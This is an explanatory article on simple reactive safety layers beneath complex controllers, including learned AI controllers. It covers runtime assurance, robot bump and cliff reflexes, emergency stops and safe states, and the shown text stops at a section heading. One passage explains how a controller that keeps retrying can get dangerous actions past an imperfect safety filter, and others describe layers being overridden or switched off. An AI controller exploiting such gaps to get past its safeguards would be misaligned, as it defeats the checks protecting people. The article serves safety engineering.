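# Simple reactive safety layers beneath complex controllers

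## What a reactive safety layer is and the argument for it

A reactive safety layer is a small mechanism that connects a machine's current sensor readings directly to a protective action, such as stopping or backing away, and overrides the machine's main controller. Engineers fit such layers to road vehicles, aircraft, robot arms and medical pumps, mostly where the main controller is too complicated to prove correct.

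The Create 3, a small floor robot that iRobot offers for education, has a simple reactive safety layer. Anyone can write the software that plans its route. Even if that software is wrong about where the floor ends, the robot detects the drop at the top of a staircase and moves away. According to *Reflexes*, a page of iRobot's developer documentation, these built-in reactions override the user's commands for as long as they last. By contrast, Clearpath Robotics warns buyers that its Husky A300, which weighs at least 80 kg, has no safeguard against driving over a cliff, so only its planning software or its operator can keep it away from the edge.

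The planner in this example is the complex controller, a term for any planner, learned policy or person whose commands the layer guards and whose correctness nobody has proved. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* describes a surgical patient who presses a button to get more morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) also treats a fighter pilot and a neural network as interchangeable in this role. Runtime assurance is the general name for monitoring a controller during operation and overriding it when safety requires.

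A safe state is a condition in which the machine can remain without causing the harm the safety layer is meant to prevent. For a floor robot, standing still is a safe state. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues give circling in clear airspace as its safe state.

The recoverable set contains all the states from which the protective action still prevents the harm. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. A car that can brake at a constant rate *a* can stop in time only while its speed *v* and its distance *d* from the wall satisfy *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance it needs. A safety layer therefore has to act at the edge of the recoverable set,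 because waiting until the harm is about to happen is usually too late.

Authority is how far, and for how long, a layer can move the machine's actuators against the commands of the controller or operator. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters has a great deal of authority because it can roll the aircraft level and pull it up at five times the force of gravity, but the pilot can interrupt the maneuver. Pilots fear nuisance activations, which are protective actions taken when no harm was imminent. In a 1995 study to measure where nuisance begins, pilots dived toward the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers of Auto GCAS decided that a recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance. A layer can easily be too cautious.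 Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) remark in *The Safety Filter* that a robot that never leaves a collision-free spot is perfectly safe, but such a robot would be of little use to many customers.

### Preferences, warnings and spare copies

Several other devices resemble a reactive safety layer but do a different job. Nav2, a software package for robot navigation, contains some of them. According to Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters*, its cost map assigns the space around each obstacle a penalty that falls off exponentially with distance. A planner looking for a low-penalty route therefore tends to keep clear of obstacles. This preference is part of the complex controller, and it does not protect anyone if the map is out of date or the planner has a bug.

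Nav2's *Collision Monitor* describes a program that sits below the planner and ignores the cost map. The program reads the sensor data directly, and if enough obstacle points fall inside a zone around the robot, it stops or slows the robot, whatever velocity the planner has commanded. It runs on the robot's ordinary processor, and its developers do not offer it as a certified safety device. A related program, the Collision Detector, can use the same sensors and similar zones, but it only reports what it finds and does not change the robot's speed. Other software can use its reports to blink a light or sound an alarm.

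The difference between a mechanism that acts and one that only warns matters most when nobody can respond. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called out the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up, while the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for a recovery. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the same point about controllers that plan with learned models of their surroundings: an alarm provides neither the backup nor the switching condition that runtime assurance needs.

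A spare copy of the complex controller helps when a computer breaks, but not when the design is mistaken, because the copy contains the same mistake. Sha describes how the Boeing 777 guards against both problems. Its triple-triple redundant hardware deals with broken parts. Its software has a sophisticated normal controller and a second, simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller is meant to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one could handle.

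The simple controller may be far less capable than the one it guards. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) applies the pattern to vehicles and drones that rely on large general-purpose AI models, and notes that the safe controller might only brake, hover or abort a landing. It describes this arrangement as separating capability from authority. The advanced controller supplies the capability, but its commands reach the actuators only while the safety conditions hold.

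### The argument

The case for building machines this way is that a layer simple enough to trust can make up for a controller that is not. Set out in full, it needs six premises:

1. From every state the layer permits, a known action avoids the harm.
2. The layer senses what matters truthfully and in time.
3. Its command prevails and has the intended physical effect.
4. It is simple enough to check and does not fail together with what it guards.
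5. It stays switched on.
6. The harms that matter show up in what it senses.

If all six are true, those harms do not happen, whatever the complex controller does.

Suppose the machine starts inside the recoverable set. At each step, the complex controller issues a command. The layer can let the command through if it would keep the machine inside the set. Otherwise, the layer substitutes the protective action, which still works because the machine has not left the set yet. The machine is therefore still inside the set at the next step, and the same reasoning applies again, however poor the complex controller is. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the modern version, with a fallback policy, a monitor that tests each proposed command and a rule for overriding the commands that fail. It requires the system to start inside the set where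 the fallback can keep it.

Sha makes the same point with a sorting example. One program sorts fast, but nobody has managed to verify it. Another, a plain bubble sort, is slow but provably correct. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or the fast program exceeds a time limit, bubble sort does the sorting instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does. Physical machines are harder because often nobody can say whether a given steering command is the correct one. Sha therefore has the layer check a weaker condition, that the machine would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. The layer rejects the command if the machine might not be recoverable, and otherwise allows it without establishing that it is correct.

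### Why the conclusion would be worth having

The layer is valuable mostly because its guarantee holds whatever the complex controller does. Commercial aviation requires evidence that failures happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and Hobbs and colleagues see little prospect of producing such evidence for a large learned controller. Even if someone could, they would have to start over with each new version. If the safety proof concerns only the layer, engineers can retrain, patch or replace the controller without redoing the proof. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, call this the promise of the architecture. It matters more the faster the learned controller changes.

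The Robotarium already works this way. It is a laboratory arena of small wheeled robots that outsiders control over the internet by submitting their own code. The operators cannot feasibly check every submission in advance, so they treat the code as a black box and filter its commands during the run, altering them just enough to prevent collisions.

Guaranteeing safety whatever the controller does is a strong claim, and Wan and colleagues show how a layer can fall short of it without anyone noticing. A layer might test each proposed action and wrongly approve a dangerous one 5 percent of the time. Many planners try again after a rejection. If every proposal is dangerous and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 percent after ten tries and 92 percent after fifty. This can happen with any controller that keeps retrying, even if it wasn't designed to defeat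 the layer. The guarantee holds for every controller only if the whole set of actions the layer would permit is safe.

Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance can increase confidence but doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. They also note that a layer adds cost and more parts that can fail, and they advise against adding one where a simple controller could do the whole job.

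### What would refute each premise

Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee only states the conditions under which a specified class of failures will not occur. This answers the common complaint that guarantees set an impossible standard by aiming at absolute safety. They seem right, so the dispute becomes whether the conditions hold. Each of the six premises is a claim about a particular machine in a particular place, and a different kind of fact would disprove each one.

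Premise 1 fails if the layer fires when its designers intended and works correctly, but the machine still does the damage. The cause is usually an error in the recoverable set. For instance, a robot may be moving too fast to stop at the edge, which is why the Create 3 has a default speed cap, described in iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides*. Worn brakes or a wet floor may also make the real machine behave differently from the mathematical model used to calculate the set.

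A hazard that produces no reading, a false reading or a late one counts against premise 2. The Create 3, for example, has no rear cliff sensors, so iRobot restricts how far it may reverse. Better programming will not help when the sensors cannot tell two situations apart. Wan and colleagues prove that if the layer receives identical input in two situations that call for different decisions, its chance of permitting a dangerous action and its chance of blocking a useful one add up to at least 100 percent.

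Premise 3 fails if a second route to the motors bypasses the layer, or if the layer's command arrives but has no effect because the wheels are skidding. It also fails when someone deliberately overrides the layer. Letting an F-16 pilot interrupt a recovery may be good design, but it means that the layer prevails only as long as the pilot allows it.

Premise 4 addresses a question that Hobbs and colleagues put as "Who checks the checker?" The premise would be false if the layer's own logic contained an error, or if a single fault could disable both the layer and the controller. Sha requires that faults in the complex software be unable to corrupt the simple part. Shared sensors are an obvious possible source of such a shared fault. If an F-16's navigation unit failed and Auto GCAS kept using its data, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the design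 includes checks that block a recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed.

Premise 5 depends on whether users leave the safety layer on. One setting disables all the reflexes on the Create 3, and F-16 pilots can turn Auto GCAS off. Records of users doing this would be evidence against the premise, and nuisance activations give them a reason to do it. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

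Better engineering of the layer helps least with premise 6. A floor robot's reflexes respond to contact and to drops. If the robot carries a camera and its software sends pictures of the household to a stranger, every reflex may work perfectly and still not prevent this, because none of them measures anything related to privacy. One serious harm that leaves the layer's readings the same as in safe operation is enough to refute the premise.

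## Bump, cliff and wheel-drop reflexes in mobile robots

A reflex is a fixed response to a sensor reading, such as backing away when something presses the bumper. Small indoor robots have relied on reflexes since the 1980s. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described the best-known early design in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986). He built the control system in layers, each with its own route from sensors to motors, whereas most mobile robots of the time ran one chain of processing that built a model of the world from sensor data, planned with the model and then carried out the plan. Brooks's level 0 kept the robot from touching things, level 1 made it wander, and level 2 sent it toward distant places that looked reachable. He debugged level 0 thoroughly before adding anything else and did not change it afterwards.

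### Level 0 of Brooks's robot

The robot was about 17 inches across and carried a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by timing an echo. Level 0 consisted of a few small programs, or modules, that ran at the same time and exchanged messages over fixed connections. The Sonar module discarded invalid readings and used the rest to map the direction and distance of obstacles around the robot.

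Two paths led from this map to the wheels. On the shorter one, the Collide module checked the map for anything directly ahead. If it found something, it sent a halt message to Forward, the module that drove the robot forward, and Forward stopped the robot. Collide sent the message whether or not the robot was moving, but it had no effect on a stationary robot.

The other path moved the robot away from obstacles. The Feelforce module treated each obstacle as the source of a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and added up the forces. When the total was significant, the Runaway module sent a command to Turn, which rotated the robot on the spot and then passed the rest of the command to Forward.

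With only level 0 running, the robot moved to an open space and sat there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives. Brooks found that fleeing and halting together worked even with coarsely calibrated sonars, presumably because the robot halted if it fled in a slightly wrong direction.

The robot ran by itself around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, fixed or moving. Brooks added that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly" and that the robot was "not invincible", since a fast enough object or a very cluttered room might still cause a collision. A few hours is also too short to establish a low collision rate. A robot that hits something once every 100 minutes on average has about a 5 percent chance of running for five hours without a collision.

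The hardware was also a weak point. Most of the processing ran on a computer elsewhere in the building, linked to the robot by slow radio, and messages between modules often got lost. This was fine for a research robot, but a halt command sent over a radio link might not arrive.

### Which layer prevails

In Brooks's design, higher layers take precedence over lower ones. Brooks called it a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can take over the role of a lower one, by blocking a message on its way into a lower module and substituting its own. Level 0 is therefore not a safety layer for the levels above it, because a safety layer has to override whatever is above it.

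In Level 1, the Wander module picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and the Avoid module adjusts that heading to steer away from obstacles, using the total force from Feelforce. Avoid's command replaces Runaway's at the input to Turn. If a bug in Avoid pointed the robot at a wall, Runaway might compute the right escape, but its command would not reach the wheels.

In Brooks's wiring for levels 1 and 2, nothing suppresses the halt message from Collide to Forward, so the robot stops for an object directly ahead whatever the higher levels command. Only this part of level 0 works as a reactive safety layer. Brooks made this choice for this particular robot, and the architecture would have let a later designer suppress the halt message too.

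Brooks argued that the layering made the robot robust. If a higher level fails to produce a result in time, it has nothing to substitute for the lower levels' signals, so the lower levels carry on. This protects against a planner that has stalled, but not against one that promptly sends wrong commands, and guarding against wrong commands is the main reason to have a safety layer.

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone experimented with subsumption and reported in 1991 that the low level should sometimes override the higher ones. Gat, who quotes them in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, points out that this contradicts the most fundamental tenet of subsumption as a robot design method.

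The Roomba, iRobot's robot vacuum cleaner, gives its reflexes priority over ordinary driving, as a safety layer must. In *Don't Fear the Robot*, Joe Jones (2020), one of the Roomba's inventors, describes the simplest program such a robot could run on. One behavior, Cruise, ignores the sensors and always commands the motors to drive forward. Another, Escape, monitors two switches behind the front bumper and spins the robot to the right if the left switch closes, or to the left if the right one does. When both behaviors send commands, a piece of code called an arbiter follows those from Escape.

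The arbiter can be very short. Anderson (2007), in *Subsumption for the SR04 and jBot Robots*, reproduces one from a textbook by Jones and Flynn. On each pass it writes Cruise's command to the variable that controls the motors, then overwrites it with the command of each active higher-priority behavior, ending with Escape, so the last command written takes effect. Anderson passes on a warning from another robot builder, Randy Dumse, that this fails if the motor routine can read the variable halfway through a pass. The motors could then receive Cruise's command to drive forward while the bumper is pressed, even though Escape has higher priority.

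In Anderson's robot jBot, a manual control knob and a radio control have higher priority than Escape, so a person can keep driving the robot during a collision response. The reflex can therefore override the software but not the operator, as in the F-16, where the pilot can interrupt a recovery.

### The Create 3's reflexes and the limits that go with them

iRobot's Roomba-based Create 3 has a multi-zone bumper, seven pairs of infrared proximity sensors at the front and four cliff sensors underneath. iRobot lists nine reflexes, all on by default except dock avoidance.

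| Reflex | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bump | Contact with an obstacle | Moves away until the bumper is clear |
| Cliff | A drop in the floor | Moves away until clear of the drop |
| Wheel drop | A wheel hanging at full extension | Drives the other wheel to get back to flat floor |
| Proximity slowdown | An obstacle close by | Slows down before a possible impact |
| Virtual wall | The signal of an iRobot virtual wall, a device for marking off an area | Moves away |
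| Dock avoidance | Moving toward the nearby charging dock | Stops forward movement |
| Stuck | Pushing against an obstacle while the wheels lose traction | Tries aggressive maneuvers |
| Panic | Being trapped and unable to clear a hazard | Tries more aggressive maneuvers |
| Gyro calibration | Standing still | Recalibrates the gyroscope |

Some of these have little to do with preventing harm. Gyro calibration maintains a sensor, and the stuck and panic reflexes get the robot moving again. Those two may even work against the protective reflexes, since aggressive maneuvers at the edge of a staircase could make the robot fall.

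Designers also disagree about how a robot should respond to a dropped wheel. According to its documentation, the ROS program *kobuki_safety_controller* makes the Kobuki, another small robot, back up after a bump or a cliff but simply stop when a wheel drops. On the older Roomba 500 series, what iRobot called Safe mode gave outside software full control until the robot detected a cliff or a wheel drop, and then all the motors stopped. Stopping makes sense if someone has picked the robot up. If one wheel is hanging over a step, driving the other wheel might rescue the robot, but a wheel-drop switch alone cannot distinguish the two situations.

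The robot has no rear cliff sensors, so its reflexes cannot stop it from backing over an edge. iRobot therefore lets it back up only briefly, and only after it has driven forward, so that it reverses over floor it has just crossed. If someone lifts the robot and puts it down elsewhere, it cannot reverse until it has driven forward again. As it nears the limit, its lights turn orange and it logs a warning. If the user keeps reversing, the robot brakes sharply and will not move further back. The limit depends on a short memory of where the robot has been, so it is not purely reactive. It suits the bump reflex well, because a robot that has just driven into something usually has safe floor behind it.

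Speed is the other gap. The cliff sensors point down, so by the time one of them registers a drop, the front of the robot is already at the edge. The default speed cap is 0.306 m/s, although the robot can reach 0.460 m/s. Like the car approaching a wall, a robot with speed *v* and braking rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. iRobot documents a limit of 0.9 m/s² on how fast commanded speeds may change. If the robot also brakes at that rate, which is an assumption, the stopping distances are:

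- at the capped speed, 0.306² / (2 × 0.9) = 0.052 m, or about 5.2 cm
- at full speed, 0.460² / (2 × 0.9) = 0.118 m, or about 11.8 cm

Going 50 percent faster more than doubles the stopping distance, and any delay before braking adds to it. Anderson's robots, for example, run their control loop 20 times a second, so a robot moving at 0.306 m/s could travel another 1.5 cm before the program reads the sensor. Heavy loads also increase the distance. iRobot advises users to lower the acceleration limit when the robot carries more weight, and if the limit also governs braking, halving it would double the stopping distance at the capped speed to 10.4 cm.

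The cliff reflex runs the same program at both speeds, and its sensors work equally well, but it may save the robot at one speed and fail at the other. It works only because the safety layer also restricts the planner with a speed cap and a reversing limit, which keep the robot inside the recoverable set described in the six-premise argument. A user can lift both restrictions with a single setting.

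A sensor that detects edges further ahead would let a robot move faster. *Using a Distance Sensor to Detect Deviations in a Planar Surface* (2024) describes a test with a small forward-facing distance sensor on a wooden table. The researchers first recorded the sensor's readings of the empty tabletop, then placed the sensor at various distances from the edge. Their method detected the edge every time from up to 35 cm away, with no false alarms, while the sensor's built-in distance estimate worked only up to 10 cm. At the braking rate assumed above, and ignoring delays, a robot could stop within 10 cm from speeds up to 0.42 m/s, and within 35 cm from speeds up to 0.79 m/s. The test was small, with four measurements at each distance on a single table.

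### How the sensors work and what defeats them

An infrared sensor that measures only how much light the floor reflects would confuse a dark floor close by with a bright floor further down. *Robot obstacle detection system*, a patent by Jones for iRobot, mostly avoids this problem by controlling where the sensor can detect light. An infrared emitter and a detector under the robot point down at an angle from opposite sides, so the beam and the detector's field of view cross only at the height where the floor should be. If the floor is lower, the lit spot moves out of the detector's view and the signal falls below a threshold. Jones sets the threshold so that the darkest available flooring still registers as floor. The emitter also flickers several thousand times a second, and the detector responds only to that frequency, so sunlight and remote controls do not interfere.

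This design treats the absence of a signal as a drop, so a dead emitter, a dirty lens or a floor too dark to reflect the beam looks the same as a staircase, and the robot backs away from safe floor. iRobot's support page *Error 6. Roomba® 500* warns that Roombas can mistake dark surfaces for drops and then back away, spin or stop with an error, and it suggests blocking off the area. eufy's *Why Is RoboVac Not Suitable for Black Flooring or Carpet?* tells customers not to use the robot on black floors at all and describes the problem as common to every robot vacuum with infrared drop sensors.

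Measurements from one robot show how narrow the range for the cliff threshold can be. In one stretch of *CREATE* (2018), a set of sensor recordings from an earlier iRobot Create, the cliff signals range from 0.05 to 0.20 depending on the floor's texture and reflectivity. The signal is close to zero when no light returns, so a threshold that accepted every floor in that stretch would have to fall between zero and 0.05.

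A false cliff alarm on a black carpet is a nuisance activation that leaves the carpet dirty, but missing a real drop is worse. According to iRobot's support page, a drop must be at least 90 mm deep to count as a cliff, so a Roomba may drive off a shallower step.

Contact bumpers are simpler. Fierce Electronics' *Robot Vacuums, Thanks For Opto Onboard* describes one with an infrared emitter and a light detector behind each section. A section that hits something moves inward and breaks the beam. The detector also goes dark if the emitter fails, so this sensor, too, reports a false collision.

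A bumper detects only what touches it, so it misses the edge of a low shelf that passes above it. Robots that carry a lidar, a rotating laser scanner, in a turret on top are especially likely to have this problem, because the turret may strike furniture that the bumper passes under. iRobot's *Roomba® Plus 400 Series Combo Robot + AutoWash™ Dock Owner’s Guide* (2025) lists a second bumper for the lidar. Even a working bumper responds only after contact, which is acceptable only if the robot is light and slow enough for the contact to be harmless.

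Sonar tends to fail dangerously, by missing obstacles. A smooth wall at a slant can reflect the pulse away, so no echo returns and the wall looks like open space. Gat mentions the resulting collisions as a known weakness of robots that act only on current sonar readings. The robot might do better if it remembered that a wall was in front of it a moment ago. Where designers have a choice, a sensor whose loss of signal stops the robot seems better.

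### Reflexes under a planner

Gat describes how robot builders brought planning back without giving up fast reactions. By the early 1990s, at least three groups had independently developed similar three-layer designs. The bottom layer, which Gat calls the controller, connects sensors to motors and has to finish each cycle within a short, fixed time. It should store almost nothing, and anything it stores should expire quickly so that outdated information cannot cause errors for long. Above it, a sequencer selects the behavior the controller should run next and records what has happened so far. A deliberator handles slow computation, such as planning a route.

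Gat's example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot twelve inches across that competed in a 1993 contest. Its controller ran a safety routine all the time, whatever the upper layers were doing. On each pass it took the first of these rules that applied:

1. After a collision while moving forward, back up slowly for a few seconds.
2. After a collision while moving backward, stop for a few seconds.
3. If there is an obstacle in the zone close to the robot, stop.
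4. If there is an obstacle in the zone further out, slow down.
5. Otherwise, speed up gradually.

The whole controller, including behaviors for following walls and avoiding obstacles, took fewer than 200 lines of code. The safety routine slowed Alfred immediately after a single detection but returned it to full speed only after a run of clear readings, so one missed sonar echo made little difference. Alfred was the only robot to complete the contest's second event, in which robots had to find their way through a maze to deliver coffee. This is good evidence that a robot with such a layer can still do useful work, though a contest is too short to measure how often the robot would hit something.

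The first rule backs the robot up instead of just stopping it. Alfred detected collisions by a change in motor current, and by then its drive mechanism was already under strain. If the controller had only commanded zero speed, the motors would have held their position and maintained the strain.

Robot vacuums made the same transition later, mostly because of cost. Jones recalls that around 2000, sensors to track its position would have added more than $1,000 to the cost of a Roomba, so the first model bounced around at random. The Plus 400 uses lidar and cleans in neat rows, but iRobot has kept the front bumper and the cliff sensors. Gat's account suggests that these are still useful because a map is a stored record of the world, which becomes wrong as soon as someone moves a chair. A lidar that scans outward from the top of the robot is also poorly placed to detect a stair going down. Even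 with these sensors, iRobot tells owners to put the dock at least 1.5 meters from any stairs so that the robot does not fall.

Larger robots can get a similar layer from Nav2's Collision Monitor. *Collision Monitor for Emergency-Stopping*, the program's announcement, presents it as an open-source version of logic common in certified safety equipment, for people who do not want to spend $10,000. According to Nav2, processing typically takes 4 to 5 milliseconds for a laser scan of 360 points and up to about 20 milliseconds for a cloud of 24,000 points. If several zones around the robot contain obstacles, the monitor applies the strictest response.

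Besides stopping and slowing down, the program has a mode that limits the robot's speed to keep it at least a chosen number of seconds, *M*, from a collision. A robot moving at speed *v* then has at least *vM* of clear space ahead. If it brakes at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so it can stop in time if *v* is at most 2*aM*. With a braking rate of 0.9 m/s² and half a second of warning, the limit is 0.9 m/s, minus some allowance for delays.

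The fixed zones need the same check. A sample configuration in Nav2's tutorial *Using Collision Monitor* has a forward stop zone that extends 35 cm from the robot's reference point and applies at every speed up to 1 m/s. A robot braking at 0.9 m/s² from 1 m/s would need 56 cm to stop. The numbers are only meant to show how to configure the program, but if someone copied them to such a robot, it would hit the obstacle even though the monitor reacted correctly. The program allows separate zones for different speeds, so the stop zone can be longer for fast driving. The tutorial's other example adds an outer zone in which the robot slows to 30 percent of its speed. Because stopping distance depends on the square of speed, the slowed robot needs only 9 percent of the distance to stop.

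As in Brooks's robot, precedence depends on how the components are connected. According to the tutorial, the monitor must be the last program to handle a velocity command before it reaches the motors. In the standard setup, a program that smooths the commands sends its output straight to the robot's base, so the user has to edit the startup file to route that output through the monitor first.

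## Emergency stops and the idea of a safe state

An emergency stop is a control, usually a red button, that lets a person halt a machine with one action. Unlike a robot vacuum's reflexes, it relies on a person to notice the danger. In its simplest form it needs no software, because the button cuts the power to the motors.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually called ISO 13850, requires an emergency stop to override everything the machine is doing. It also requires that people be able to press the button without first considering what will happen. This amounts to premise 1 of the six-premise argument, that a known action avoids the harm from every permitted state, because people would have to think before pressing if stopping were sometimes dangerous. The standard exempts machines that an emergency stop would not make safer, so the premise evidently fails for some machines.

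### How the button works

Engineers wire an emergency stop so that most faults stop the machine. While the machine runs, current flows through closed contacts in the button to a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that supplies power to the motors. The current holds the contactor shut against a spring. Pressing the button opens the contacts and stops the current, so the spring opens the contactor and cuts power to the motors. A broken wire, a loose terminal or a dead power supply has the same effect. If the button had to send a signal instead, a broken wire might go unnoticed until someone pressed the button and the machine kept running.

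This arrangement still fails dangerously if a contact welds shut, or if a crushed cable lets current bypass the button. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the previous edition of the standard, requires the push to force the button's contacts apart through rigid parts, without relying on a spring. Designers also add a second channel, with two sets of button contacts on separate circuits and two contactors in series in the motors' supply, so either contactor can cut the power.

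A second channel is little help if the first has already failed unnoticed, so the equipment compares the two and prevents a restart if they differ. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens reference design that does this. Its checks detect at least 99 percent of dangerous failures in the button and the contactors.

The button latches when pressed, and the machine stays stopped until someone releases the latch by hand. Releasing the latch must not start the machine, but only allow a separate start command to work. The 2006 edition permits a reset only where the stop was triggered, which makes it harder for a colleague at a distant panel to restart a machine with a person still caught in it. Some conveyors have a pull rope along their length instead of a button, and staff must inspect the whole length before resetting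 the rope.

### Stop categories and automatic stops

The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. As Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, explains them, they differ in what happens to the power:

- Category 0 removes power from the machine's actuators immediately.
- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then removes it.
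- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts but gives the least control over the movement. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop can take its robot arms off their programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path, but the motors have to work properly while it slows down. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes a compromise in which the motors brake the arm and the controller removes their power after about one second. If the arm's tool slowed evenly from 2 m/s over that second, it would travel another meter.

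An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so the power always ends up off. Category 2 suits a pause in the work. The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows a stop to leave the power on when the work requires it, but the machine must then monitor that it stays still.

Unlike an emergency stop, which a person triggers, a protective stop is triggered by a sensor. This makes it a reactive safety layer in the full sense, because nobody has to notice the danger. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, from a robot manual, gives the example of a presence sensor connected to a safety input on the robot's controller. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both kinds of stop, independent of each other. It also requires safety mats, which detect people stepping on them, to respond to a weight of 30 kg on a disk 8 cm across.

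The sensor has to be far enough from the machine that the machine stops before a person reaches it. ISO 13855, the standard for placing such devices, gives the minimum distance as *S* = *KT* + *C*, where *K* is the person's approach speed, *T* is the total time from detection to standstill, and *C* allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and a total time of 1.1 seconds, *KT* alone is 1.76 m.

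ISO calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and forbids using it as a substitute for guards and automatic stops. It is likewise a backup under the European Union's regulation. This is probably mainly because someone needs time to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button. If this takes one second, an arm moving at 2 m/s travels 2 m before it begins to slow down. A worker whose sleeve is caught in a roller may not be able to reach the button at all. The button is still useful on a machine with good guards, because a person can notice smoke or a colleague's shout, which the machine's sensors may not measure.

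### Stopping when a signal disappears

A watchdog timer applies the logic of the closed contact to software. The timer counts down, and the program has to reset it at regular intervals. If the program crashes or stalls, the timer runs out and triggers a stop or a restart.

The same method works for a radio link. Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a humanoid robot, where an external controller sends the robot safety messages by radio. If the messages stop, a watchdog timer expires and the robot stands still. Brooks's robot, by contrast, would have kept moving if a halt message had been lost.

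With a watchdog timeout of half a second, a machine moving at 1 m/s travels half a meter before it starts to stop. A shorter timeout reduces this distance, but brief radio dropouts then cause more unnecessary stops. A watchdog detects only missing signals, so a program that issues dangerous commands on schedule can keep resetting it.

Railways use similar devices in case a driver is incapacitated. A dead man's pedal applies the brakes when the driver's foot comes off it, but an unconscious driver's foot may hold it down. In 2003 a driver near Waterfall in Australia had a heart attack at the controls. The weight of the driver's legs probably kept the pedal down, and the train derailed on a curve, killing seven people.

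A vigilance device requires repeated actions from the driver instead of steady pressure. If the driver does nothing for a while, it sounds a warning, and if the driver still does not respond, it applies the brakes. A train at 160 km/h covers 2.7 km in a minute, so a device that waits a minute before sounding its warning may brake too late if the driver collapses just before a red signal.

### Four machines that are harder to stop safely

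All these devices end in a stop, so they protect people only if stopping is safe. A robot arm holding a load comes close to meeting this condition. Electric arms normally have brakes that springs apply when the power goes, so the joints lock quickly. But an electromagnetic gripper lets go when it loses power, and the load may fall on someone. ISO notes that magnetic clamps and brakes may have to keep running during an emergency stop. The European Union's regulation does not allow anything the machine is holding to fall, even in a power failure. A gripper that a spring holds closed can meet this requirement without power.

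The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, also warns that a hydraulic arm can drop on a worker if a line leaks and the pressure falls. Locked brakes can do harm too if the arm is pinning someone against a wall, so ISO requires that an emergency stop not interfere with the means of releasing trapped people. A robot arm does have a safe state, which it can usually reach in about a second, but designers have to decide in advance which parts should lose power and which should keep it.

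A train on open track can also stop and wait, although stopping may take more than a kilometer. If the train is on fire in a tunnel, stopping exposes everyone on board to the smoke and may force them to escape on foot, so operators generally try to drive a burning train out of the tunnel or to the next station.

In November 2000, a fire on a mountain railway at Kaprun, Austria, damaged a train's hydraulic lines. The loss of pressure automatically stopped the train inside a tunnel, and 155 people died. Stopping a train after a fault is usually safe, but this train could reach a safe state only by moving out of the tunnel.

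A car braking at 5 m/s² from 30 m/s stops in 6 seconds and 90 m. If it stops in a live traffic lane, its occupants and the people in vehicles behind are in danger, because approaching drivers may not expect a stationary car. The shoulder is safer, but reaching it takes longer and requires working steering and a view of the next lane, either of which may have been lost in the failure that made the car stop.

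The engineering society SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when an automated vehicle should not continue its trip. The vehicle may stop in its lane or leave the lane first, depending on what still works. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to two ISO standards for road vehicles and gives pulling over to the roadside as its example.

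Stopping a vehicle still leaves some risk, and the right way to stop depends on the surroundings. Robotaxis that stopped in their lane have blocked traffic, while in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian as it pulled over. The second outcome was much worse, but it does not show that stopping in the lane is the better rule on a fast road.

An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by losing power. Even circling in clear airspace requires a working controller and lasts only until the fuel runs out. The lasting safe state is on the ground. An aircraft over an ocean may be hours from a place to land, and everyone on board remains at risk until it has landed.

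The F-16's Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft up to give the pilot time to take over again, but it does not try to land. In the Arizona incident that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the aircraft had been losing an average of more than 900 feet per second, so it would have fallen another 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds. The maneuver saved the pilot, but only because someone was able to fly the aircraft afterwards.

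### Balancing humanoids

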